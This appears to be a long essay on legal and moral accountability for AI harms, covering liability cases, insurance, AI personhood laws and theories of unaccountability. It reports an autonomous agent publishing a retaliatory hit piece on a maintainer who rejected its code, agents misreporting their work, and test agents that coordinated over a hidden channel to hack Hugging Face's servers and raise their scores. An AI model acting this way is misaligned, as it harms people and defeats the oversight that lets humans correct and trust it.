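A court can often order compensation without understanding the model. *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, separates the question of who is to blame when an AI system causes harm from the question of who has to compensate the victim. It argues that the two questions require different information and that answering one does not settle the other.

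In the pharmacy example, a court applying strict liability would need to know that the chatbot was defective, that its advice made the customer ill and which company supplied it. To blame the head of product safety, the court would also need to know what she had learned about wrong doses before the release and whether she could have acted on it. The court would learn more about this from internal emails and test results than from the model's weights. The model's opacity is a greater obstacle when the claimant has to prove that a different design would have prevented the error, because someone then has to explain how the existing design produced it.

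This distinction helps the people who rely on existing law, since it removes the need to solve Matthias's problem about control before paying anyone.

### Moffatt, Mobley and Benavides

The best-known example of this position is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, a body that decides small claims, ruled on in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, but the airline did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88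 in damages.

Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation, so he did not need to know how the chatbot worked. The airline gave the tribunal no information about that, and he got his money without anyone explaining the error. The decision does not bind other courts, and the tribunal did not decide whether the company that built a chatbot would owe anything.

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the supplier of hiring software rather than the employers that used it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed him to pursue claims that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. She accepted that Workday could be liable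 as the employers' agent if they had delegated applicant screening to it, but she rejected his separate theory that it was an employment agency.

In May 2025 the judge let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. Workday had told the court that users of its software rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, so the group could be very large. Hilbert writes that the case held a company liable as a principal, but the 2024 order only let the claims go ahead, and it treated Workday, the vendor, as the agent. The two orders established that a vendor can become a defendant even though the employer makes the hiring decision, but neither found that the software had discriminated.

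A jury decided *Benavides v. Tesla*, which arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and that it had exaggerated what the system could do.

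On 1 August 2025 the jury found Autopilot's design defective and Tesla's warnings inadequate. It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The compensatory damages came to about $129 million, so Tesla's share was:

$129 million × 0.33 = about $43 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. The jury could blame both a human driver and a manufacturer without having to decide whether Autopilot itself was at fault. Assigning blame is much harder when no human is driving and several companies supplied the system.

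### How juries might divide the fault

The percentages matter because, under some legal rules, a small difference in fault makes a large difference in money. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share, as Tesla did on the compensatory damages. Under joint and several liability, victims can collect everything the defendants owe from any one of them, so Tesla might have had to pay the whole $129 million and try to recover McGee's part from him. In the few places that keep contributory negligence, a victim who is even slightly at fault gets nothing.

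Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested how people divide fault when an AI system is involved. They gave each of 199 American participants two of four invented cases, such as a scammer using a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

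In the first round, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI. When they could no longer do so, they shifted some of that blame to the user or the victim instead of the deployer in 27% to 73% of the responses that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted. If real juries behave this way, a rule against assigning fault to the AI could reduce the victim's compensation.

The participants read short descriptions online and did not deliberate, whereas real jurors hear evidence and argument for days. Nguyen and colleagues still suggest a narrow remedy, which is to make anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care jointly and severally liable. A 2026 Colorado law instead divides fault between developers and deployers in proportion to their contributions. The rule applies to discrimination claims over important decisions that covered automated systems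 materially influenced. In both cases, a legislature would be changing or clarifying the ordinary rules because of AI, which weakens the claim that those rules are already sufficient.

### Whether insurers will cover AI harms

A market version of this position holds that if the law makes companies pay for AI harms, they should want insurance, and insurers should charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them. Insurers have begun to move in two directions.

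General insurers have been writing exclusions for AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from a business's general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion that covers any actual or alleged use of AI, for policies that insure against claims over directors' conduct and professional mistakes. Insurers do not have to use such clauses, so a business's cover depends on its own policy.

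Specialist insurers have started to sell cover for what other insurers exclude. In 2025 the Canadian start-up Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers claims against a company whose AI tool performs worse than expected. Armilla gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. If that chatbot gives 10,000 answers a month, the expected number of wrong answers rises from 500 to 1,500. A mistake among the original 500 would not by itself trigger a payment, although it could hurt a customer as much as the mistake that hurt Moffatt.

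Insurers' exclusions for AI losses suggest that they expect successful claims and do not yet know how to price them, since an insurer has little reason to exclude a loss that nobody could sue over. The exclusions therefore do not show that the law fails to assign responsibility. But they could leave victims uncompensated, because a small business without cover may be unable to pay a large judgment. Specialist policies that pay out when a system's performance declines are better evidence that a market can produce some accountability by itself, because the insurer has to find out how well the system performs. However, the insurer reports its findings to the company that bought the policy, and an injured customer may never see them.

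### Harms without an obvious defendant

Moffatt, Mobley and the Benavides family all knew whom to sue. Air Canada's chatbot was on the airline's website, Mobley had applied through Workday's software, and the police could identify the car and its driver. Each claimant could also identify a specific loss. Tort law works most smoothly under these conditions, according to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025).

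One of Hilbert's own examples shows what happens without them. An American healthcare algorithm used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. It therefore underestimated the needs of Black patients, who had to be sicker than white patients to get the same extra care. A patient who did not get that care could hardly have learned why from her own treatment, because the pattern was visible only across many patients' records. Hilbert adds that no system yet tracks AI harms, so nobody knows how many such cases never reach a lawyer.

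Even when the deployer is known, the parties can dispute what part the system played in a decision. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a 2023 class action against the American health insurer UnitedHealth, brought by families of patients who had died. The families allege that a tool called nH Predict denied care that doctors had approved, that the company knew 90% of the tool's denials were wrong, and that it relied on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the tool was only a guide and never decided coverage. To determine the tool's role, a court needs good evidence of what staff did with its output, and UnitedHealth holds most of that evidence.

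The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers it uncertain whether existing liability rules can cope with general-purpose AI. It adds that companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk, which makes it harder to trace a harm to a particular design choice. AI agents add to the difficulty. In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan observes that the law has recognised non-human persons for two thousand years, from Roman associations to companies and Hindu idols, but those persons have always had human officeholders to question, prosecute or replace. An AI agent can act without any identifiable human in that position. The plaintiffs suing over the 2026 Hugging Face break-in can at least name a developer, but someone harmed by an anonymous agent may have a valid negligence claim and no one to sue.

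## The case that capable AI systems could answer for themselves

If an AI agent causes harm and nobody can find a human behind it, perhaps the agent itself should answer for the harm. This is the most literal version of the claim that accountability follows from capability. To answer for its conduct, an agent has to understand what the rules require, give reasons for what it did and change its behaviour after a forum has judged it. Supporters think a machine could one day do all this, and we could then hold it to account much as we do a company.

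### The parallel with corporations

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List starts from the fact that people already hold some non-human agents responsible, such as firms and states. Economists and political scientists can't explain what these organisations do without ascribing beliefs and goals to them. List takes this as a good provisional reason to think they really are agents. The same reasoning applies to many AI systems, but also to many animals, which cannot bear responsibility.

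List therefore adds three conditions for responsibility: an agent must be able to judge its options as right or wrong and respond to those judgements, have access to the information it needs to judge them, and control which option it takes. A company can meet the first condition through its procedures, for example if its ethics committee can stop a project. Outsiders can then challenge the company with moral arguments and get an answer in the same terms. List did not think any AI system of the time met the conditions, but he saw no reason in principle why electronic hardware could not.

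List also accepts that AI systems can create responsibility gaps. Parents shape their children but do not normally answer for what those children do as adults, and similarly, designers, owners and operators answer only for their own part in what an AI system does. He doesn't infer that the machine must be responsible for the rest, because something can cause damage without being responsible for it, as a hurricane does.

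One objection is that a company can respond to moral arguments only because its staff can. List replies that different mechanisms can produce the same ability. This is reasonable in principle, but a court can question or prosecute a company's officeholders, and Rajagopalan points out that an AI agent may have none. Language models can now discuss right and wrong fluently, but a court could not simply trust a model's stated reasons, because some agents in the test by Shapira and colleagues misreported their own work.

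List wants regulators to allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or a legal representative that has taken over its responsibility, is fit to be held responsible. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral machines is too demanding, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality. It also argues that an agreement can transfer responsibility to people only if there is an independent reason to hold them responsible. This second objection is a serious problem for assigning blame but matters less for compensation.

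### What an accountable agent would have to do

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) describes what a software agent would have to do to take part in an accountability process. Before anyone asks a question, the agent has to choose plans that it can defend later and record, for each decision, the situation, the options it considered, the reasons for its choice and the result. When someone demands an account, it has to select the relevant parts, because few people could read the whole record. It then has to answer follow-up questions, including what it would have done in other circumstances. Finally, it has to accept a judgement and carry out a remedy, such as correcting the error or changing how it works.

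They illustrate this with a hypothetical earthquake response. A robot carrying supplies takes a longer route to make way for a robot rescuing casualties. The supply robot meets an obstacle not on its map and arrives hours late, by which time the injured people are much worse. The human operator asks why it did not request a new aerial survey. The robot answers that its rules allow this only for important missions when the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour for all the robots and sends a large drone with the urgent supplies.

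The robot does not have to fear punishment for this to work. It only has to keep good records, answer questions and follow the new rule. A more capable robot could probably give a more useful account. But its answers lead back to decisions people made. Somebody decided that a map could be almost a day old, and the injured might want to ask that person why. Later in the example, several drones break down because the operator postponed their maintenance, and the operator has to answer to a supervisor.

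Cranefield and Oren offer a research agenda and have not built such an agent. They leave open how complete the agent's records should be and how it should summarise them. They also assume that someone already has the authority to question the robots and change their rules. A stranger harmed by an anonymous agent would not have that authority.

### Personhood as a bundle of duties

List's conditions require a machine that can make moral judgements. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, avoid this requirement by treating personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. An AI system could be subject to penalties and able to make contracts without being conscious or having a vote.

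Some legal systems already treat nonhuman things as legal persons or allow claims against them. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, partly to recognise the local Māori people's relationship with it. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim, because the owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies.

Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it causes harm years later, there may be nobody to sue. They consider requiring every agent to have an owner or guardian, but think this fails when that person dies, disappears or hides. However, a regulator could order hosting companies to switch off any agent that has lost its owner, which might be simpler than making the agent a legal person.

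The ship is an awkward precedent for the claim that accountability follows from capability, because it understands no rules and can't explain itself. It is a useful defendant because it is worth a lot of money and a court can seize it.

### How sanctions might work

An AI agent would need something that a court could take away. Leibo and colleagues suggest adapting the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner gave a slave to do business with. The owner was liable for that business only up to the value of the fund. A modern agent might have to hold registered capital or insurance before it could trade.

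An AI agent might also need a registration certificate, which a court could suspend or revoke. The companies that supply the underlying AI models would check the register and refuse to serve an agent without a valid certificate.

Suppose an agent that manages deliveries has a fund of $10,000 and causes $1 million of damage. A court gives the whole fund to the victims, which leaves:

$1,000,000 − $10,000 = $990,000

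The victims have recovered 1% of their loss. If the law makes the owner or developer pay the rest, a person or company is accountable after all. If the law limits recovery to the fund, as it did with the *peculium*, the victims lose $990,000.

Compulsory insurance could cover the difference. If the chance of such an accident were 1 in 1,000 each year, the expected loss would be $1,000 a year, and the premium would have to be somewhat higher. The agent might pay it out of its earnings. But the insurer's money ultimately comes from the people and companies that buy its policies, and any damage above the policy's limit raises the same problem.

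A small fund also encourages recklessness. Suppose the owner could gain $20,000 by having the agent take a shortcut with a 5% chance of causing the same damage. If the owner had to pay for all the damage, the shortcut would lose money on average:

$20,000 − (0.05 × $1,000,000) = −$30,000

If only the agent's fund were at risk, it would be profitable even for an owner who had to replace the fund:

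$20,000 − (0.05 × $10,000) = $19,500

A regulator could require a larger fund, but having to hold $1 million in reserve would make an agent too expensive for many uses.

### Penalties for a system that can be copied

An AI agent may be able to escape a penalty by copying itself and obtaining new credentials, whereas a person can't easily change her body or relationships. The owners of a "phoenix company" do something similar when they abandon its debts and start again under another name. Leibo and colleagues would make this harder with non-transferable identifiers, deposits that agents forfeit for bad conduct and permanent records of which agent created which. New agents from an operator with a bad record might start on probation. In one version of the scheme, an agent's supervisors and organisation are also penalised for its misconduct, so a suspicious newcomer would have trouble finding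 anyone to vouch for it.

These measures could work for agents that depend on a few large model suppliers, which Leibo and colleagues assume will cooperate. They would do little about someone who downloads a model and runs it on a private computer, and an operator who wanted to stay anonymous would have good reason to do that.

Even if an agent can't escape a penalty, the penalty may not matter to it. Leibo and colleagues cite an argument by Salib and Goldstein that the threat of losing property can deter AI systems that own it. This works only if a system's goals give it a reason to keep the property and it expects to be caught. A copy restarted from an earlier version would not remember the penalty. Some writers conclude that nobody can sanction an AI system.

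Sanctions also have purposes that don't depend on the system's preferences. A court could take a faulty agent out of use or order someone to correct it. But regulators can already make a manufacturer recall a faulty car without treating the car as a person, so this is a weak reason for treating an agent as one.

### Whether personhood would shield the people behind a system

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually creating a legal status for robots, under which the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The resolution was not binding and listed the idea as only one possible solution. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, whom List quotes, objected that manufacturers were trying to absolve themselves of responsibility for their machines.

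Legal critics of the idea had a precedent in the International Tin Council, which a group of states set up to control the price of tin. The council borrowed heavily and could not repay its creditors when the price collapsed. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found no rule that would make the member states pay. Courts can make a company's owners pay its debts but rarely do, and there may be no established rules for doing this with a new kind of legal person.

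List replies that electronic personhood would not excuse designers, owners or regulators any more than corporate personhood excuses directors. He is right about their own misconduct. But corporate personhood usually protects shareholders from the company's debts, and electronic personhood could likewise protect an agent's owner. If the law kept the owner fully liable, the owner would not get this protection, but the delivery agent's personhood would then add at most $10,000 to what the victims could already claim. Treating an agent as having legal duties might still help victims if it made the deployer vicariously liable for the agent's breaches. Otherwise, personhood mainly helps when nobody can find an owner, and a fund helps then only if someone made the agent set one up beforehand.

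California has blocked one version of the shield without mentioning personhood. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) explains that, since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue as a defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

### Laws against AI personhood

The European Union never created electronic persons. In October 2020 its Parliament adopted a resolution on civil liability stating that AI systems have neither legal personality nor a human conscience. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on the people and organisations that supply and use AI systems.

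Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, traces the first ban to Idaho in 2022, where the bill's sponsor warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The Idaho law denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and the environment. In 2024, Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI.

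By June 2026, at least nine state legislatures had considered or passed such laws, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). That count includes North Dakota, but Liebman points out that legislators there removed the ban before passing the bill and kept only a general definition of "person". Oklahoma's House passed its bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that Tennessee's governor signed a law excluding AI from legal personhood, although The Regulatory Review still listed the state's bill as pending in June. Missouri's *HB 1769*, which repeats much of *HB 1462* from 2025, would also declare every AI system non-sentient and bar anyone from marrying one.

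Supporters of these laws often share Sharkey's concern. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports that lawmakers and legal experts worry about companies using AI personhood to evade responsibility. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, which draws on legislative history and conversations with state representatives, finds that the states judged personhood by genetics. Neither reason depends much on how capable an AI system is.

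The bans may also leave a loophole, because they do not affect corporate personhood. Linda Halsey, whose article Liebman cites, argues that Idaho's ban conflicts with the legal status of companies run by AI. And a later legislature could repeal any of these laws.

An AI system could therefore meet all of List's conditions and still not be a legal person in Idaho. The Whanganui River is a legal person, though it meets none of them. A system may need to be capable to explain and correct its own conduct, but capability alone does not make it accountable. A legislature or court would still have to decide who can demand an explanation, what the system can lose and who pays the other $990,000.

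## The case that some systems are too autonomous for any accountability scheme

Two groups of researchers argued in 2026 that nobody can answer for what some AI systems do. Their claim challenges an assumption shared by people who want to build accountability, those who rely on existing law and those who would hold machines themselves to account. One group offers a mathematical proof, and the other a study of published research, interviews and one notorious AI agent. If either is right, better records, audits and laws would not be enough for those systems, and people would have to make them less autonomous or stop using them.

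### A theorem about loops of people and machines

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, begin with a hospital where AI agents share out ventilators. The agents override the doctors' protocol and a patient dies. The doctors did not make the decision, and the developer could not have foreseen it. Tibebu and Shemtaga ask whether anyone could fairly divide the responsibility among the people and agents involved. A fair division has to satisfy four axioms:

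- Nobody bears responsibility for an outcome unless their actions had a causal effect on it.
- Nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome, given what they knew and did.
- At least one person or agent has a substantial share, so that responsibility does not dissolve into tiny fractions.
- The shares add up to one, which leaves no responsibility unassigned.

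These axioms can conflict when people and AI agents form a loop in which each influences the next. For example, a diagnostic model passes its findings to a treatment model, which makes a recommendation to a doctor. The doctor's response then goes back to the diagnostic model. To predict the result, the doctor must predict the models' outputs, and each model's output depends partly on how the others respond.

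Two numbers between 0 and 1 represent how hard an agent is to predict. Executive autonomy is the proportion of its actions that fall outside what its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is, roughly, the proportion of its beliefs that the supervisor could not work out from her own. Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply the two and argue that nobody in the loop can foresee the outcome with a probability above one minus the lowest product. In a loop of n members, the shares can then add up to one only if that product is no higher than:

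threshold = 1 − 1/n

Suppose the loop contains one doctor and two AI agents, so the threshold is about 0.67. If both agents score 0.9 on each measure, they exceed it:

product = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

largest share for each member = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19

largest total = 3 × 0.19 = 0.57

Assigning the other 0.43 of the responsibility to anyone in the loop would break the foresight axiom. It cannot go to anyone outside the loop either, because the theorem concerns outcomes that only the loop's members affect. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that audits and oversight boards could not solve the problem, since they change how people divide responsibility but not what anyone could have foreseen.

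The paper's own examples are less alarming. In a simplified version of the hospital, the product was only 0.175, far below the threshold. For a group of automated traders it was 0.621, and it crossed the threshold only when the group was given more autonomy. In a third example, officials review AI drafts of policies without sending anything back to the software, so there is no loop and the theorem does not apply. All these numbers are assumptions, not measurements of real systems.

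### Problems with the proof

Courts do not follow the foresight axiom. Under strict liability, a manufacturer can owe full compensation for a defect it could not have foreseen. Negligence does require that a reasonable person would have foreseen that kind of harm, but courts do not reduce the damages because the harm was unlikely.

Suppose a drunk driver has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting someone on his way home, and he hits a pedestrian. The axiom would limit his share of the responsibility to 0.01. Even if the pedestrian were assigned another 0.01, the remaining 0.98 would belong to nobody, although no AI was involved and the driver is clearly accountable.

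This example also casts doubt on the claim that a fair division always exists below the threshold. The proof requires the foresight of everyone involved to add up to at least one. Tibebu and Shemtaga take this requirement from a legal principle about causes without deriving it from their model, and it is usually false for unlikely accidents.

For common outcomes, the proof has the opposite problem. It first limits how much information each member of the loop has about the outcome, and then treats this as a limit on how probable the member can think the outcome is. But a trader who knows nothing about her company's AI agents can still expect a loss tomorrow with a probability of 40% if the company loses money on 40% of days. An inequality in the paper's appendix includes this base rate as a separate term, but the bound that the theorem uses leaves it out. In a loop of three, each member could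 foresee such a loss with a probability of 0.4:

3 × 0.4 = 1.2

The members could therefore together bear all the responsibility, even if the agents were completely unpredictable. The theorem is wrong about common outcomes, and the axioms conflict for rare ones whether or not any AI is involved.

The proof also excludes the people a court would probably consider first, such as the developer who trained the models and the manager who bought them. Tibebu and Shemtaga reason that only the members of a loop affect its outcome, because an outsider cannot change the rules by which they respond to one another. But an outsider can still affect the outcome by changing the information to which the members apply those rules. In their hospital example, an agent that allocates resources is outside the loop but exchanges information with the treatment model inside it. The developer and the manager also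 affect what happens to patients, so either could take some of the missing 0.43.

Larger loops pass the test more easily. The threshold is 0.5 for two members, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. If the product is 0.81, three members can take at most 0.57 of the responsibility, but six could take 1.14, which is more than enough. The hospital could pass by adding three more doctors to the loop. This is hard to reconcile with Nissenbaum's problem of many hands, in which responsibility becomes harder to assign as more people contribute. The axiom that requires one substantial share is meant to stop responsibility from spreading too thinly, but six members with a sixth each would satisfy it unless the minimum share was above 0.17.

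A system that passes the test might still leave an injured person with no one to question. In a loop of one doctor and two agents, the axioms allow two-thirds of the responsibility to go to software, which cannot pay compensation unless someone gives it a fund. The model also has no forum, so it can show whether shares of responsibility add up but not whether anyone would have to explain the harm.

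Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems, each with five people and five agents, and found no exceptions. Exceptions were almost impossible because they calculated the unassigned responsibility with the same formula that gives the threshold. They acknowledge that the tests check only the model's internal consistency. In a separate simulation, the agents were highly autonomous, averaging about 0.83 on both measures, but only 6.9% of the systems crossed the threshold when the required minimum share was very small.

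### Sharing responsibility above the threshold

Above the threshold, Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest assigning responsibility to groups. The doctor and the treatment model might together be responsible for a harm that neither could have foreseen alone. They propose calculating a group's share with Shapley values, which Du and Chen tested as a way of dividing blame among AI agents, or with Choquet capacities, which allow a group to count for more than its members do separately. They leave the details to a companion paper. They also cite the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's research on communities that manage shared resources through several overlapping authorities.

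Their legal precedent is joint and several liability, under which each defendant may owe the whole amount however little of the harm it could have foreseen. The precedent therefore helps their proposal but weakens their theorem. If a court found the hospital jointly liable with the developer, the patient's family could collect everything from the hospital without anyone calculating how much of the harm each could have foreseen.

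Society could also tolerate some unassigned responsibility. If the shares had to reach only one half, the threshold for a loop of three would rise:

1 − 0.5/3 = 0.83

The system with a product of 0.81 would then pass. The theorem shows at most that one demanding way of dividing responsibility among individuals can fail. It does not rule out the methods that courts already use when dividing responsibility that way is impractical.

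### Twenty conditions for unaccountability

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue without mathematics that some arrangements make accountability impossible "regardless of effort". They derived 20 conditions, in nine categories, from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, including engineers, lawyers and researchers who study how AI affects society.

Some of the conditions develop Nissenbaum's barriers, such as the spread of responsibility along a chain of companies. Others go beyond them. An agent may start other agents faster than anyone can trace what they do. The person formally in charge may lack the authority to stop the system. Oversight may weaken as developers hand the system on and nobody remembers how it works. The interviews also showed that many people who build AI have never come across the ethical standards for their own profession, a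 problem the 15 papers had missed.

Nguyen and colleagues compare being accountable to being a company director. An institution's rules create the position and give it to someone who can be expected to do the job, so expertise alone does not make anyone a director. In the same way, an institution can hold an actor accountable only if that actor can justify its conduct, submit to judgement and face consequences. If an arrangement contains no such actor, there is nobody to hold accountable. Nguyen and colleagues call this "constitutive" unaccountability because the lack of accountability is part of the arrangement itself.

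They turned the conditions into 20 questions and applied them to OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents on a personal computer. They found 17 of the 20 conditions. The three they did not find were people deferring to the system's judgement, people claiming it was too complex to govern, and pressure to make a profit.

The high count is weaker evidence than it seems. Three of the questions ask whether the AI system is a legal person, has the characteristics of a natural person, and can understand or learn from consequences. Meu INSS, the Brazilian pension app, would fail all three, but the audit court still held INSS accountable for it. Nguyen and colleagues also count OpenClaw's open-source licence, which disclaims all liability, but a licence is an agreement with the software's users and cannot normally take away a bystander's rights. They accept that their choice of OpenClaw, which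 they describe as the most autonomous agent system with public documentation, may partly explain the result.

### The matplotlib incident

Their main example is a February 2026 incident involving an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun, which submitted a minor change to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) explains that the volunteers who maintain the library had received so much poor code from AI agents that they made a new rule requiring any new code to come with a human who could show that they understood it. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, therefore closed the agent's request.

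The programmer Willison (2026) noted that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* reports that the agent later apologised, but Nguyen and colleagues note that it immediately continued submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

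At first, nobody knew who was running the agent. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh used public records to show that the agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The hit piece appeared about eight hours in. He considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, but its operator could still have told it beforehand to retaliate against anyone who got in its way.

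The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. The operator had also switched between models from different companies so that no single company could see all of the agent's activity. Longterm Wiki reproduces Shambaugh's complaint that the operator never explained why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

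The agent's instructions had come to include the line "Don't stand down". In a statement quoted on the forum Hacker News, the operator could not say which model had introduced or changed some of the lines, but suspected that the instructions had drifted after the agent joined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

Shambaugh therefore got part of an explanation, and the public could question and judge it. But it is hard to impose consequences on an anonymous person. The operator could have switched the agent off on any of those six days. A comment posted from the agent's account nevertheless argued that operators have less control than employers, because a boss can retrain or dismiss a subordinate while an operator can only add a note to the instructions.

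A second error that month had a very different result. The news site Ars Technica covered the incident in an article with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site admitted this in a statement, which drew more than 1,300 comments, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. AI had produced damaging text about Shambaugh in both cases, but Ars Technica had a known reporter, an editor and a reputation to lose.

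### Whether effort really makes no difference

Shambaugh wants rules that make AI agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, and that make operators liable. Online platforms would enforce these rules. If such rules had worked in February, he would have known on the first day whom to question.

Nguyen and colleagues could accept this, because they claim that no effort can succeed while the arrangement stays as it is, and they allow that the arrangement can change. They say an organisation can remove some conditions with existing measures, such as naming a responsible person, while most of the others require new rules or different incentives. They also describe conditions that no reform could remove, such as an AI system's inability to experience punishment or remorse. Even then, they say, the law could make a human liable regardless of fault.

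"Regardless of effort" therefore means "without changing the arrangement", which is a much weaker claim, since most efforts to improve accountability do change the arrangement. Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that transparency cannot help has a similar weakness. If better explanations make an agent easier to predict, Tibebu and Shemtaga count the agent as less autonomous. Transparency then cannot help at a fixed level of autonomy, because they define any help it gives as a change in that level.

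A convincing case that accountability is sometimes impossible would involve a known developer and deployer, both willing to cooperate, and still nobody who could properly answer for the harm. The matplotlib incident does not fit because the operator chose to hide, and an anonymous human could have written the same post. Autonomy did make the problem worse, since the agent could work for days without stopping. The operator may also not have known why the agent's instructions changed, but that does not excuse failing to keep track of them.

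### Limiting autonomy until someone can answer

In practice, this position implies that nobody should let an AI system act alone until someone can answer for what it does. Tibebu and Shemtaga describe their threshold as a design constraint for fields such as healthcare and finance, where the law requires human accountability. Engineers would have to keep a system's autonomy below that threshold. Nguyen and colleagues mention restricting deployment as one remedy where accountability is impossible in principle.

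The theorem's limit would be surprisingly loose. In the example with one doctor and two agents, the hospital could bring the product below 0.67 by reducing each agent's executive autonomy from 0.9 to 0.74:

0.74 × 0.9 = 0.666

The agents could still do things the doctor would not approve almost three times out of four. Hospital regulators would probably want a stricter limit. They would also need a reliable way to measure both kinds of autonomy, which Tibebu and Shemtaga have not yet tried on a working system.

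A simpler rule would let a system do alone only what a particular person or organisation has agreed to answer for. Matplotlib's rule about new code already does this. It worked, because Shambaugh could reject the agent's change without judging the code's quality. But no such rule covered the blog post, which the agent could publish without asking anyone. A limit on autonomy works only where somebody, such as a software project, a bank or a hosting company, can refuse access. Like a register of AI agents, it would miss people who run models on their own computers.

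The obvious reply is that limiting autonomy is itself a way of designing accountability. Somebody has to set the limit, check that deployers respect it and answer for mistakes. A regulator that bans a system because nobody can answer for it still makes the deployer answerable for using the system at all. The claim that some systems are too autonomous then becomes a strict version of the view that accountability has to be designed.

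It still differs from that view when the arrangements are not ready. A company could otherwise release a system first and add records, appeals and remedies later. Under a limit on autonomy, the company has to wait until it can show who will answer for the system. Matplotlib lost very little this way, because the agent was offering only a minor improvement in speed. A hospital that held back a good diagnostic system for the same reason could harm patients the system would have helped, and those patients might never learn that they had reason to complain.

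## Whether the law reaches a developer that intended no harm

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. As far as anyone knows, no one at OpenAI had told them to. The incident is a good test of the claim that existing law already assigns responsibility, because the usual obstacles to a lawsuit were missing. OpenAI admitted the agents were its own, described the test they had been taking, and could pay for the damage.

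### Who learned what, and when

*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the attack lasted about two and a half days. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), citing a complaint that draws on OpenAI's own account, reports that about 1,200 agents were communicating through a hidden channel and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability without the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity. The agents attacked Hugging Face to get data that would raise their scores.

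On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, writes that the company had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not tell whose model was responsible. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days after it happened, from Hugging Face. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models, including one it had not released, had carried out the attack. Until OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face could not have named a defendant, even with good records of what happened on its servers.

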